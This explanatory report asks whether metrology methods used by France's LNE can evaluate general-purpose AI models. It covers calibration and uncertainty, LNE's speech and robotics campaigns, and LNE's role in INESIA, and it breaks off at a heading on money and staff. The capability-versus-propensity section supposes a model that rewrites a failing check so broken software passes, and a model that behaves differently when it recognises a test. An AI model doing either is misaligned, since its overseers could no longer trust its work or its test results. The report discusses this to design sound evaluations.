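# Can task-specific metrology evaluate general-purpose AI models? The case of France's LNE

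## What metrology asks of a test, and why general-purpose models are a hard case

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers units, the physical references that embody them, the calibration of instruments against those references, and the estimation of uncertainty in results. France's national metrology laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), has also tested artificial intelligence for over fifteen years. Until recently, it mostly tested systems built for a single task. According to LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, France created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in February 2025, with LNE taking part. INESIA's subject includes large language models, which will attempt almost any task a user can describe. It is unclear how much of a method built for rulers, thermometers and single-purpose software applies to these models.

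LNE opened in 1901 inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers to meet industry's need for measurements and tests. A 1978 law made it a public body under the industry ministry, and since 2005 it has headed the French metrology network, ten laboratories that maintain the national references and compare them with those of other countries. *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), a report by two state inspectors, counts just under 600 staff and about 5,000 clients. It describes LNE as both the reference laboratory for the public authorities and a seller of calibrations, tests and certificates on a competitive market. Sales bring in most of the money, with €47.0 million in 2024 against €24 million in state subsidies. The largest contract, worth about €2 million a year, is with the interior ministry for checking breathalysers.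 It illustrates the purpose of metrology, since a reading that can lead to a driver losing a licence has to mean the same thing anywhere in France.

### The vocabulary, worked on a thermometer

Metrologists take their terms from two documents by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members are eight international organisations. The first is a vocabulary, the VIM, whose third edition is available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The second is a guide to measurement uncertainty, the GUM. Its current text, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is the 1995 version with minor corrections.

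Suppose a laboratory owns a thermometer and wants to use it at 30 °C. GTC's *Calibration of a thermometer (GUM H3)*, a page from the manual of a program for uncertainty calculations, reworks the GUM's own example of what to do. A technician compares eleven readings of the thermometer, $t_k$, with the corresponding values of a temperature reference standard, $t_{R,k}$. The difference $b_k = t_{R,k} - t_k$ is the correction that each reading needed. The technician then fits a straight line through the eleven corrections:

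$$b(t) = y_1 + y_2\,(t - t_0), \qquad t_0 = 20\ \text{°C}.$$

If the readings lay between 21 °C and 27 °C and the fit gave $y_1 = -0.17$ °C and $y_2 = 0.002$ per degree, the correction at 30 °C would be −0.17 + 0.002 × 10 = −0.15 °C. A reading of 30.00 °C would then become a result of 29.85 °C. This example covers most of the vocabulary.

A laboratory has to know what it intends to measure before it takes a reading. The JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". In the entry's example, a steel rod is in a room at 23 °C, but the measurand is its length at 20 °C, the temperature given in the specification. Steel expands as it warms, so the rod is slightly longer at 23 °C, and the laboratory has to calculate the difference and subtract it from the measured length. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the third edition,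 concludes that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

But a definition specifies a quantity only in limited detail. "The temperature of the bath" is precise enough for a cook but too vague for a laboratory working to thousandths of a degree, because water near the heater is warmer than water at the wall. *On the measurand definition* (Mari, 2006) borrows the example of a bored hole, whose "diameter" is clear enough until someone wants more accuracy than the hole's roundness allows. At that point the word no longer picks out one number. The JCGM calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, which a better instrument cannot reduce.

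The standard supplies the reference values. The JCGM allows a reference value to be either a true value, which nobody knows, or a conventional value, which is known because people have agreed on it. A laboratory usually gets a reference value from a certified material, a device such as a stabilised laser, a reference procedure, or a comparison between standards.

Calibration, as the JCGM defines it, has two steps. The technician first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values of the standard, including the uncertainties of both, and then uses that relation to turn later indications into results. The thermometer still reads 30.00 °C after calibration, and the technician applies a correction to that reading, whereas in everyday speech "calibrating" a device often means adjusting it until it reads correctly.

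Another laboratory calibrated the standard against a better one, and so on up to a national or international reference. The JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* requires that chain to be documented and unbroken, with every calibration contributing to the uncertainty of the final result. People outside the field tend to miss the JCGM's caution that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

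Influence quantities are quantities that affect a reading but are not what the test is meant to measure, such as how deep a thermometer's stem sits in the water. The current VIM defines the term narrowly. In the JCGM's entry *2.52 influence quantity*, the temperature of a micrometer counts as one, but the temperature of the rod being measured does not, because it can enter into the definition of the measurand. The GUM and OIML's *influence quantity* (2022) use an older, wider sense, which covers any quantity other than the measurand that affects the result. The wider sense is more useful for software, where it is harder to separate the instrument from the object being measured.

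When the same technician repeats a measurement soon afterwards, the scatter of the results shows its repeatability. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists the conditions that must stay fixed: the procedure, the operators, the measuring system, the operating conditions and the place, with the repeats made over a short period. Reproducibility is agreement between results when conditions like these change. The JCGM lists different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may use different procedures. A laboratory with a badly placed heater can have excellent repeatability because it gets the same wrong result every time, and the error is likely to be noticed only when a second laboratory repeats the measurement.

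All of this contributes to measurement uncertainty, which the GUM, as reproduced in JRC's *Uncertainty*, defines as a parameter for the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. The JCGM's entry *2.26 measurement uncertainty* divides its components by how a laboratory evaluates them. Type A evaluation uses statistics on series of measurements, while Type B uses experience or other information, such as the standard's certificate. The total also includes uncorrected systematic effects. Taking a thousand readings instead of eleven therefore reduces one part of the uncertainty but may leave the larger part unchanged.

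For the fitted line the statistical part has a simple form. Writing $u$ for a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation,

$$u^2(b) = u^2(y_1) + (t-t_0)^2\,u^2(y_2) + 2\,(t-t_0)\,u(y_1,y_2),$$

where the last term, a covariance, is there because errors in the intercept and the slope are linked. The total is smallest near the middle of the eleven readings and grows on either side, so the correction at 30 °C is less certain than the one at 24 °C. It also depends on the thermometer continuing to follow a straight line above 27 °C. The eleven readings give no means of checking that, and the formula includes no allowance for its being false.

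Metrologists still disagree about how to define "uncertainty". The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Some 900 people attended a webinar on the idea in July 2025. About 450 gave an opinion, two thirds of them in favour, but half also said they needed more justification. The working group kept the older, mathematical definition in its draft of the VIM's fourth edition, which entered its ballot in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*.

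### From a narrow system to a general-purpose model

In a test of an AI system, the system is the object being measured, like the steel rod. The instrument is the set of test items and the rules for scoring the answers.

To test a program that turns speech into text, people first transcribe a set of recordings and agree on the wording. These transcripts are the reference data. The program transcribes the same recordings, and the tester counts the words that differ. A laboratory can define the measurand in one line, for example the share of words the program gets wrong on French radio news. It can also list the likely influence quantities (background noise, accents, the microphone). Engineers can settle awkward decisions, such as whether "10" matches "ten", in a protocol. A second laboratory using the same recordings and protocol should then get nearly the same figure.

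A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks that its makers never specified, and the most capable ones are called frontier models. The same model may translate a contract and debug a program. If a user asks it to shorten a letter of complaint, hundreds of different letters would be acceptable, so a person or another program has to judge the answer instead of comparing it with a single agreed text. The model also often runs with a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a different harness, the same model may succeed at a task it failed before. The tester then has to decide whether to test the model alone or the model with its harness.

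Behaviour also varies with context, including the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and any role that the instructions assign. A tester can treat the wording of a prompt like the temperature of the micrometer, as a disturbance to average out or correct. Or the tester can treat it like the temperature of the rod and define the quantity being measured as performance *with this prompt*. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different numbers for the same model, and readers cannot tell from a leaderboard score alone which one the tester made.

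### Capability and propensity

What a model "does" can refer to its capability or its propensity. Suppose a programmer gives a model software that fails an automatic check and asks it to get the check to pass. Capability concerns whether the model can find and repair the fault, given good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Propensity concerns whether it tends to rewrite the check instead, so that the broken software passes. A model that is able to make the repair might still rewrite the check, even though nobody asked it to.

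A capability test is meant to measure a model's best performance, which testers bring out by working on prompts, tools and computing budget. This work is called elicitation. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because poor elicitation can also cause failure. A propensity test is meant to measure how often the model behaves a certain way across a range of settings. The tester has to specify those settings, including how hard the repair was, what the instructions said about the checks, and whether the model had reason to think that someone would look. A tester who pushes the model towards the behaviour changes how often it occurs.

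In physical measurement, too, a test can disturb the thing it measures. The JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery it is connected to. The reading then needs correcting, and one can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, its results would need correcting too, but it is far from obvious what quantities one could use to calculate the correction.

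### Three questions

LNE's own specialists recognise that metrology is an imperfect fit even for AI in general. In a presentation titled *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, Agnes Delaborde, who heads the laboratory's AI evaluation department, raised questions about most of the metrological principles. Under units, she asks which units and reference metrics to use. Under calibration, she asks how to calibrate a simulated test bench, and under uncertainty, what the influence factors and the system's operating domain are. She also asks where reference values should come from, and whether methods and values can generalise far enough as the technology changes. The committee behind the GUM is at a similarly early stage. Its working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and one of the main conclusions, according to the JCGM minutes, was that metrologists and AI researchers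 still need a shared terminology.

For general-purpose models, these worries come down to three questions. The first is whether a tester can define the thing measured closely enough that two laboratories would be measuring the same thing. "Word errors on French radio news" is easy to define that closely. "Reasoning ability" or "tendency to deceive" may be more like the diameter of a hole that is not round, in which case definitional uncertainty limits the result however many test items the laboratory runs.

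Metrology requires testers to estimate the uncertainty of their results. They can easily measure variation between runs by repeating the test. Uncertainty from prompts, harnesses, judges and errors in the reference answers is harder to estimate, but a range that leaves it out will be too narrow.

Another question is whether the result holds outside the test. A score comes from a limited set of items under conditions the tester chose, but the people who rely on it care about requests outside that set. The thermometer's owner faced the same difficulty when he wanted to use it at 30 °C after a calibration that stopped at 27 °C. But temperature is a single scale, so it was clear that 30 °C was three degrees beyond the calibrated range. It is much harder to say how far a hospital's or a bank's use of a model is from the items on which a laboratory tested it.

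## How LNE tests a narrow AI system

These questions are easier to answer for a system built to do one job, and LNE has evaluated many such systems. LNE (2025) claims more than 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. In *Review of challenge initiatives*, Avrin (2020), then head of LNE's AI evaluation department, put the total at over 950 systems. Both figures come from LNE, and neither is a count of the different tests it has designed. LNE often runs campaigns in which several teams submit systems for the same task, so a single campaign can add dozens to the total. QUAERO, which covered speech, translation and question answering, had 32 participants, while the ROSE contest for weeding robots had four.

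### From a task to a score

*Evaluation campaigns* (Avrin, 2023) defines a benchmarking campaign as a comparison, at a given time and place, of AI systems designed to automate a specific task. The result therefore describes particular systems at a particular time. In a chapter for the OECD, Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester looks only at its inputs and outputs. The same test can therefore compare hand-written rules with a neural network.

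A badly defined task can make a campaign fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a series on detecting and tracking topics in the news. According to Messina and colleagues, its central concepts were too vague and the series stopped after three rounds. The tester also needs to define the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Success rates in the speech-recognition campaigns that the chapter lists ranged from 75% to 97%, depending on the type of speech and the noise, so a score means little unless the tester also states the domain. *The ETAPE speech processing evaluation*, by Galibert, Leixa and colleagues, specifies the domain for a campaign on French speech as television and radio shows with both prepared and spontaneous speech, including passages where people talk over each other.

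The next step is the protocol, the rules that every participant follows. LNE coordinated METRICS, a European project that ran robot competitions in healthcare, infrastructure inspection, manufacturing and farming. According to LNE (2023), the first round in 2021 was a dry run to check the protocols, and the 2022 and 2023 rounds measured progress. Organisers can easily change an unworkable rule after a dry run, but if they change it between two scored rounds, they can no longer tell whether the robots improved or the test got easier.

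METRICS also tested each robot on separate functions and on whole tasks. In the farming contest, for example, robots had to identify plant species before they tried weeding a field. If a robot recognises weeds reliably but leaves them in the ground, the fault probably isn't in its vision. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists three field campaigns and three data-based campaigns for each competition. The data-based campaigns use stored images, sounds or video, so they are much easier to repeat under the same conditions, but they can't reveal physical failures such as a robot getting stuck in a furrow.

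Reference data can also be outlines that people draw around objects in images. For robots, the reference may be a human operator's result or a physical measurement. Messina and colleagues note that in many campaigns human performance is 100% by definition, because humans wrote the answers and removed the cases they were unsure about. This gives the tester a clean standard, but the score then covers only the clear cases. If the transcribers drop every mumbled sentence, the test doesn't measure how the program handles mumbling.

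The organiser has to withhold the reference answers until the systems have run, since a developer who had them could tune a system to the test. ETAPE's organisers planned to distribute their data afterwards. Other researchers could then check and reuse the work, but the data could no longer serve as an unseen test.

The last choice before the run is the metric, which can be difficult even for a narrow task. In *Structured and Extended Named Entity Evaluation in Automatic Speech Transcriptions* (2011), Galibert, Rosset and colleagues dealt with programs that find names of people and places in speech. Annotators had marked the names on a clean manual transcript, but the programs marked them on automatic transcripts, which contained errors. The tester therefore had to align the two texts before scoring.

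Messina and colleagues compared eight evaluation campaigns by NIST and LNE with 36 published AI benchmarks. The benchmarks more often had automatic scoring and exact reproducibility, while the campaigns were closer to real use. They attribute this difference to sponsors commissioning campaigns for their own applications, which seems plausible. Metrological rigour is therefore partly an aim for LNE, and not every test it has run has achieved it.

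### A worked example: errors in speech recognition

Suppose LNE tests the program for transcribing French radio news. The usual metric is the word error rate. Software aligns the program's output with the reference transcript and counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). If the reference is "the train leaves at ten" and the program writes "train leave at about ten", it has made one error of each type. That is three errors in five reference words, a word error rate of 60%.

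In this invented test the reference has 10,000 words, and the program makes 420 substitutions, 180 deletions and 100 insertions:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} = \frac{420 + 180 + 100}{10\,000} = 7.0\%.$$

The recordings come from 50 speakers with 200 words each. The program does well on some and badly on others, and the standard deviation of the 50 individual error rates is 4 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then

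$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.57 \text{ points},$$

and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. The result is 7.0% ± 1.1 points.

Errors in the test come in clusters. If the program struggles with someone's accent, it will struggle through most of that person's 200 words, so the later words add less new information than the first few. In this example, 10,000 clustered words give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Treating them as 10,000 separate trials gives a standard error of about 0.26 points and an interval of ±0.5, which is too narrow. In the extreme case, a test with 10,000 words from one presenter would measure that presenter's error rate very precisely and give almost no information about anyone else.

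The program's future users care how well it works on speakers who were not in the test, so speakers are the unit of sampling. This affects how LNE should spend its money. Doubling the number of speakers would lower the standard error from 0.57 to 0.40, while doubling the length of each recording would lower it only to about 0.54, if errors within a recording were otherwise independent.

Comparing two programs is easier than it would seem from their separate intervals, because both transcribe the same speakers. The tester can subtract one program's error rate from the other's for each speaker and then calculate the uncertainty of the average difference. Speakers who are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the other, so the subtraction cancels much of that variation.

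The ±1.1 accounts for random variation in the choice of speakers and little else. If 60 of the 700 errors were only "10" for "ten", a protocol that accepted both would lower the error rate to 6.4%. Mistakes in the reference transcript can also change the error rate. The formula also doesn't correct for a poor choice of speakers, such as using 50 trained newsreaders to represent everyone who talks on the radio. A useful report therefore gives the program version, the protocol, the kind of speakers and the date next to the 7.0%.

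### QUMPHY: uncertainty in a single reading

In the speech example, the AI system was the object being measured. LNE also works on AI systems that form part of a measuring instrument, where each output is a reading and needs its own uncertainty. QUMPHY, a European metrology project planned for 2023 to 2026, studies this problem for photoplethysmography, in which a sensor, such as the one in a smartwatch, shines light on the skin and records how much comes back. The signal rises and falls as blood volume changes with each heartbeat.

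*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) lists sixteen partners, including LNE and the German and British metrology institutes. The guide covers six problems: estimating blood pressure, classifying hypertension, and detecting or estimating atrial fibrillation, vascular age, sleep apnoea and breathing rate. QUMPHY's main papers focus on blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

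*Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) compared up to seventeen models on the same data. Some used the raw signal, some used images made from it, and others used features such as the time between beats. Deep networks that used the raw signal did best in both tasks.

For blood pressure, the data came from surgical patients, and the reference values came from sensors inside an artery. When the same patients appeared in the training and test data, the best model's average error in systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual numbers) was 8.0 mmHg. When all the test patients were new, the best error was about 12.4 mmHg. Guessing the median of the training data would have given an error of 14.9 mmHg. Withholding the test signals from training was not enough to show how well the models would work on new patients, because a network can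 learn features specific to a patient's pulse. The errors for known and new patients are different measurands, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise either.

For atrial fibrillation, the team used more than 100,000 segments of 25 seconds each, recorded with a wrist device. The dataset's original split distributed the cases unevenly and inflated the scores, so the team reassigned people to keep each person in only one subset. The best models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.85 in the results table and 0.87 in the text. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random segment with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The test set had 15,377 segments but only 24 people, five of them without atrial fibrillation, so the speaker problem recurs here in a more severe form.

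Other tests of the same task have given much better figures. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) cites a study of 122 patients in which a smartphone app found every case and correctly cleared 98.9% of the people without the condition. In the QUMPHY comparison, models set to find at least 80% of affected segments correctly cleared at most 76% of the others. The studies don't contradict each other, because the devices, people and recording conditions differed, but someone could quote either result as "the accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection from a pulse signal".

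A clinician also needs to know how far to trust the reading for an individual patient. Harris and colleagues give the example of a drug that a doctor prescribes only when a measured quantity exceeds a limit. The doctor can prescribe it with confidence if the whole uncertainty interval lies above the limit, but it may be better to measure again if the interval straddles the limit. This approach fails if intervals labelled 95% contain the true value only 80% of the time.

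*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of producing such uncertainties. In a deep ensemble, researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points and measure how much the copies' predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by repeating the prediction with random parts switched off. In quantile regression, the network learns to predict the ends of an interval directly. Other techniques, such as conformal prediction, correct a model after training. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to adjust the intervals until they cover the intended share of true values.

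The team then checked whether the stated uncertainties matched what happened. Machine-learning researchers call this match "calibration", which is not the comparison with a standard that metrologists mean by the word. A common check for classifiers is the expected calibration error. The tester groups predictions by their stated probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b - p_b \rvert,$$

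where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, $p_b$ is their average stated probability and $f_b$ is how often the condition was really present. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation to 100 segments, of which 80 have it, and a 10% probability to another 100, of which 10 have it. The first group is off by 0.1 and the other by nothing, so the error is 0.05.

No technique came out best overall. The ranking depended on the task, the way of expressing uncertainty, the metric and whether the team assessed the whole test set or smaller groups within it. Assessing smaller groups matters a great deal for patients. Suppose blood-pressure intervals contain the true value for 99% of people with ordinary pressure but only 75% of people with high pressure. If five people in six have ordinary pressure, the overall coverage is exactly 95%, and a check on the whole test set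 would find no problem. Bench and colleagues argue that testers should choose criteria to suit the use, which here means a doctor with only a few measurements from one patient. Even with a narrow task, physical reference values and several national metrology institutes taking part, the work did not produce a single preferred method for stating uncertainty.

### Uncertainty from data and from retraining

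LNE's own modelling has concentrated on two sources of uncertainty. *Métrologie appliquée au numérique et à l'innovation* (Grenon, 2024) records a session at the Académie des technologies in January 2024, where Nicolas Fischer, head of LNE's data science and uncertainty department, explained the work. One of his examples was a network that outlines titanium dioxide particles in microscope images. EU rules require laboratories to check whether the particles in a product average more or less than 100 nanometres. Many things could affect the answer, including the number of particles in the sample, the microscope, the network's design and training, and new images unlike those it was trained on. Fischer's team chose to model the uncertainty of the inputs and what he called repeatability, which he considered the most important.

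Input uncertainty comes from noise or corruption in the data. The standard approach describes its effect on the network's output as a single bell curve, which Fischer said works poorly in practice. For example, slight noise might make the network outline two touching particles sometimes separately and sometimes as one large particle. The measured sizes would then form two clusters, and a single bell curve would peak between them, at a size the network hardly ever reports. An alternative is to rerun the network thousands of times, adding random noise each time, but this can take too much computation for deep networks. LNE instead builds a mixture of several bell curves step by step, which can follow such a shape with less computation.

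Fischer used "repeatability" to mean how much retraining a network changes its predictions. The term usually refers to repeated readings with the same thermometer, whereas retraining is more like building a second thermometer to the same design. He said a good estimate would ideally take 1,000 or 10,000 trainings, each of which can last several days. At three days each, 1,000 trainings would occupy one machine for more than eight years. LNE instead starts from one solution and searches the area around it for others, which lets it estimate the variation without most of the retraining.

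Fischer said LNE still had to develop a framework to combine all the sources. Agnès Delaborde, speaking at the same session, was more pessimistic about tests in general. She said testers know that lighting strongly affects a smart camera and can quantify the effect, but they usually do not know exactly which factors affect performance. An uncertainty estimate can include only the factors they have identified.

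### What simulation adds

Simulation helps with the factors that testers do know about. LNE put its LE.IA Simulation platform into service in 2023 and, according to de Mercey and Pillet, can use it to test several million variations of an environment. A tester can add fog to a simulated scene without changing anything else, and run the same scene again after a software update. On a real street, the tester has to wait for fog, and the traffic and light will have changed by the time it comes. The platform tests only the algorithm, not the robot's control loop or processing time. LE.IA Immersion, which opened in May 2024, includes some of those physical limits by placing a real robot in a simulated environment. An error in the simulator can also affect every variation, so if it models how fog scatters light wrongly, every foggy scene will be wrong. Delaborde told the Académie that a simulation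 model is harder to calibrate than the physical parts of a test bench.

### What the method depends on

LNE's method works best with a bounded task, an agreed answer, a stable system and a known population of inputs. LNE's own campaigns show what happens when some of these conditions are missing.

A bounded task lets the tester cover most of what the system will have to do. Messina and colleagues report that in LIHLITH, a campaign from 2020 to 2022 on chatbots for cooking recipes, the success rate was about 60% for systems with a set task and below 30% for open dialogue. Open dialogue is harder for the chatbot and also harder to test, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might say.

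When a task has no agreed answer, a low score may reflect the reference more than the system. In LNE's translation campaigns, systems scored around 35% on a metric that accepted only one correct translation of each text. Human judges, who could accept equally good alternatives, put performance above 70%. Speech recognition mostly avoids this problem because people usually agree on what a speaker said.

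A test result also applies only to the version tested. A laboratory that tests version 3 of a transcription program has no measurement of version 4, even if the developer changed only a few lines of code. For a narrow product with occasional updates, the laboratory can rerun the test on the same recordings.

The tester also has to know which inputs the system will receive to choose a fair sample of them. When LNE tested walking robots in a climatic chamber, their success rate on stairs ranged from 40% to 100% depending on temperature. For face recognition, Messina and colleagues give a success rate above 99%, but LNE's REPERE campaign used high-quality television footage with good lighting and well-framed faces. That figure is good evidence of how well a system would work for a broadcaster indexing its archive, but not for a security camera in a car park at night.

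## LNE's move into generative AI and its role in INESIA

General-purpose models meet few of these conditions. LNE nevertheless committed to evaluating them when it signed a framework agreement in May 2024 with Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Eight months later, both became members of INESIA.

### The agreement with Inria

LNE's *AI* (2024), which announced the agreement, lists three objectives. The first is research on security risks and on protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models. The second is to develop new tests and give companies and public bodies somewhere to run them, with priority for systems covered by the EU's AI Act. The third is a recurring international campaign to "certify the performance" of general-purpose models on generic and specific tasks.

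LNE has plenty of experience with campaigns, but certification is a more ambitious goal. Unlike a campaign result, a certificate states that a product meets a set requirement, and buyers expect this to remain true after the test. LNE has certified products since the 1980s. A certified kettle has the same design as the next one off the production line, but a developer can change a language model and keep its name. Somebody would also have to decide how well a model must perform a generic task, such as summarising a document, to be certified. The announcement contains no such thresholds or list of tasks. De Mercey and Pillet mention the recurring campaigns in their account of the agreement but leave out certification, perhaps only for brevity.

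### Four members and two accounts of their missions

The French government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so it cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name, and its members have to do the work. Two government bodies steer it: the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE).

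The four members have different expertise. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into systems and how to have outside laboratories check security products. Inria has researchers, and PEReN is a government team that gives regulators technical help with digital services. LNE, the only metrology laboratory among them, contributes its test protocols and its experience running evaluation campaigns.

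Accounts of INESIA's missions differ slightly. LNE lists evaluating the reliability and performance of models, "securing advanced models" and supporting regulation. De Mercey and Pillet also list performance and regulation, but in place of securing models they have the analysis of systemic risks to national security. (In the AI Act, systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.)

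These two descriptions could refer to the same work, but taken literally they need different tests. A tester can find out whether a model is secure by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. Finding out whether it threatens national security requires establishing how much the model could help someone attack, say, a power grid, which is a capability test and depends on good elicitation. A model could resist every attempt to tamper with it and still be very useful to an attacker with legitimate access.

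### The roadmap

De Mercey and Pillet report that in early 2025 LNE was still waiting for the SGDSN and the DGE to give INESIA a roadmap. INESIA presented one about a year after its launch. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*, the roadmap covers 2026 and 2027 and has eleven projects divided among three areas and a cross-cutting strand.

| Area | Work that LeMagIT describes | Bodies it names for the work |
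|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for at least 16 national regulators | None |
| | Quarterly briefings on the AI Act | DGE |
| | An open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content | ANSSI, PEReN, Viginum (the agency that monitors foreign online interference) |
| | SEPIA, on the security of AI products | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, licensed security laboratories, the defence ministry's AI agency |
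| Systemic risks | An independent assessment of systemic risks | INESIA's members together |
| | Evaluation of AI agents | None |
| | France's role in the network of AI safety institutes | None |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on specific evaluation tasks | None |
| Cross-cutting | Research monitoring, annual scientific meetings, shared test infrastructure | A working group |

LeMagIT names LNE individually only in connection with SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025. The SEPIA team is listing known attacks on AI systems and ways to prevent them or limit the damage. Next, it plans to develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product. Outside auditors would carry these out, probably with certification from ANSSI.

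Penetration tests are difficult to standardise because their results depend on the auditor's skill. A skilled auditor may find a weakness in a day that another would miss in a week, so a product may pass because its auditor was less skilled. A protocol can reduce this variation by fixing the time, the tools and a minimum list of attacks. It can't do much about attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and new attacks on language models appear often.

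La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ANSSI, in heavy demand for assessments of systems containing AI, was looking for a contractor to give the SEPIA group a second opinion on how it planned to run future evaluations. Seeking a second opinion is sensible for the same reason as the dry run before the METRICS robot competitions, and it suggests that the method was still open to revision that summer.

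Of INESIA's activities, the open challenges most closely resemble LNE's earlier campaigns. If INESIA runs them the same way, LNE could reuse much of its experience in writing protocols and withholding reference answers. But LeMagIT found the details of the challenges unclear, and INESIA had not published dates for its most important deliverables.

### Performance, dangerous capabilities and propensities

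De Mercey and Pillet describe one language-model project by LNE, its 2024 contribution to a comparison of how large language models perform in different languages. LNE intended to bring the comparison into INESIA. The comparison is useful because a French hospital or ministry choosing a model needs to know how well it works in French, and developers often advertise scores from tests in English.

Such a comparison also suits LNE's method fairly well, although it needs more care than a word error rate. Suppose a laboratory takes 1,000 questions in English, has them translated into French and gives both versions to a model. The model answers 100 questions correctly only in English and 40 correctly only in French. It does equally well or badly on the rest in both languages. The gap is then

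$$\frac{100 - 40}{1000} = 6.0 \text{ points}.$$

Both versions contain the same questions, so the tester can use the paired comparison from the speech example. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{100 + 40 - 60^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.2 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval is about ±2.3 points. The model seems clearly worse in French.

But the translator may have made some questions harder. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions that the model answered correctly only in English turn out to be ambiguous in French, and the laboratory finds no other faulty questions. It should remove those 30. Of the remaining 970 questions, the model answered 70 correctly only in English and 40 correctly only in French, so the gap falls to 3.1 points. About half of the original gap came from the translation, which the ±2.3 margin did not account for. The laboratory could avoid translation by writing new questions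 in French, but it could then no longer compare results question by question and would have to show that the two sets were equally difficult.

A comparison like this gives almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. INESIA's programme covers that subject under systemic risks. LeMagIT describes the first project in this area as a counterweight to the developers' own analyses. It writes that outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say about offensive cybersecurity and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. That is a little too strong, because Britain's AI Security Institute runs some tests of its own, but it fairly describes how little independent evidence France had produced. INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways to reduce the risks, and build test datasets. They plan to do the same for AI agents, models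 that use tools to carry out a series of actions.

As LeMagIT describes it, none of this work is explicitly about propensities. The agent project would be a natural place to test for them, since an agent that can delete files or send messages has many more opportunities to do something nobody asked for. But the project could also include only capability tests that count finished tasks.

LNE's documented work on language models is therefore mainly about performance. Its share of the systemic-risk projects isn't clear. All four members are supposed to contribute to them, and LNE's knowledge of protocols and uncertainty would be useful. LNE would need partners for much of the subject matter, because judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen requires a biologist.

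### Access to models

LeMagIT reports that INESIA's members were active in 2025, but it mentions no published evaluation of a specific model and no pre-release access to models. The omission is weak evidence that there was neither, especially since a body steered by the defence secretariat might keep some results confidential.

In late 2026, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, was still calling for closer relations with developers. Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence* reports his view that evaluation depends on developers sharing information such as a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. His remarks suggest that INESIA's members did not routinely have access to such information.

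LNE can score a model's answers without its weights, as it does when it tests a narrow system as a black box. But a laboratory that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, so it can be sure that the version hasn't changed between tests and can give a second laboratory exactly the same model. A laboratory that uses the developer's online service has to trust the developer on both points. The weights don't include any filters or hidden instructions in the public product, so a thorough tester would want access to both the weights and the product.

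Sportisse avoided a question about which criteria make a good evaluation and referred to the AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He thought it more important for France to have its own criteria, because developers would have a reason to talk to an institute with private test benches. This is a reasonable bargaining strategy, but it partly conflicts with INESIA's promise in its roadmap to share datasets, test scripts and tools as open source. INESIA could publish its software and protocols and withhold only the questions, much as LNE has withheld reference answers. Outsiders would then have to trust INESIA on the quality of the questions.

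INESIA may gain some influence through cooperation with other countries. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* reports that the French and German governments agreed in Bonn on 17 July 2026 that their bodies for evaluating the most advanced models would work together more closely. They also want to strengthen the expertise of the EU's AI Office, which supervises such models under the AI Act. A developer would probably find it harder to refuse a joint request from two large countries and the AI Office than one from LNE or Inria alone. But their declaration did not specify any projects or funding.

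### Money and staff

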